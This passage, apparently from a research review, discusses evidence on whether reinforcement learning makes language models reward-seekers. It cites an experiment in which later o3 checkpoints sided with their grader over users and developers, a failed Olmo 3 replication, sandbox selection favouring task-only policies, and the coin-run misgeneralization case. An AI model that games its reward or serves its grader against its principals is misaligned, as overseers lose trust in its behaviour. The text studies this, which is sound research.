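The toy model's result is still some way from a safety bound. Even in a single environment, reward-seeking can win in the model if it earns more from the start or improves fast enough to catch up. The essay calls several of its assumptions unrealistic, including that each attempt falls neatly into one of two kinds and that getting better at a task does not help a reward-seeker do it. A reader replied that arithmetic also generalizes well and has nothing to do with seeking reward. Variety in environments should favour honest general skills as well as suspect ones, and the model does not establish which it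 favours more.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from a real training run. The experiment used four versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of a run without safety training. Synthetic documents taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and that its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided more with the grader. The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), explains that this was expected because tracking the grader reliably earns reward under almost any reward function. But the experiment compared different amounts of training, not narrow training with varied training, so it supports only part of the argument.

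The effect may not occur in every model either. In December 2026, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reported that the same test did not show the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning. One failed replication on a different model does not overturn the o3 result. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* also calls it far from certain that motives of this type will arise, especially with techniques such as inoculation prompting, and treats reward-seeking as one of a family of motives that training could favour.

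Narrow training also has drawbacks. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) considers agents that must weigh a task against another objective, such as not disturbing people. If agents in a sandbox are copied only for succeeding at the task, selection favours a policy that always takes the task action, whatever objectives the designers built in, because selection acts only on what the agents do. An agent that can adapt to the sandbox will drift toward the same policy.

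Højmark and colleagues recall another problem, from a video game that rewarded an agent for collecting a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. Both rules earn the same reward as long as the coin stays there, so testing within the training range could not have told them apart. The designers would have had to let the coin's position vary.
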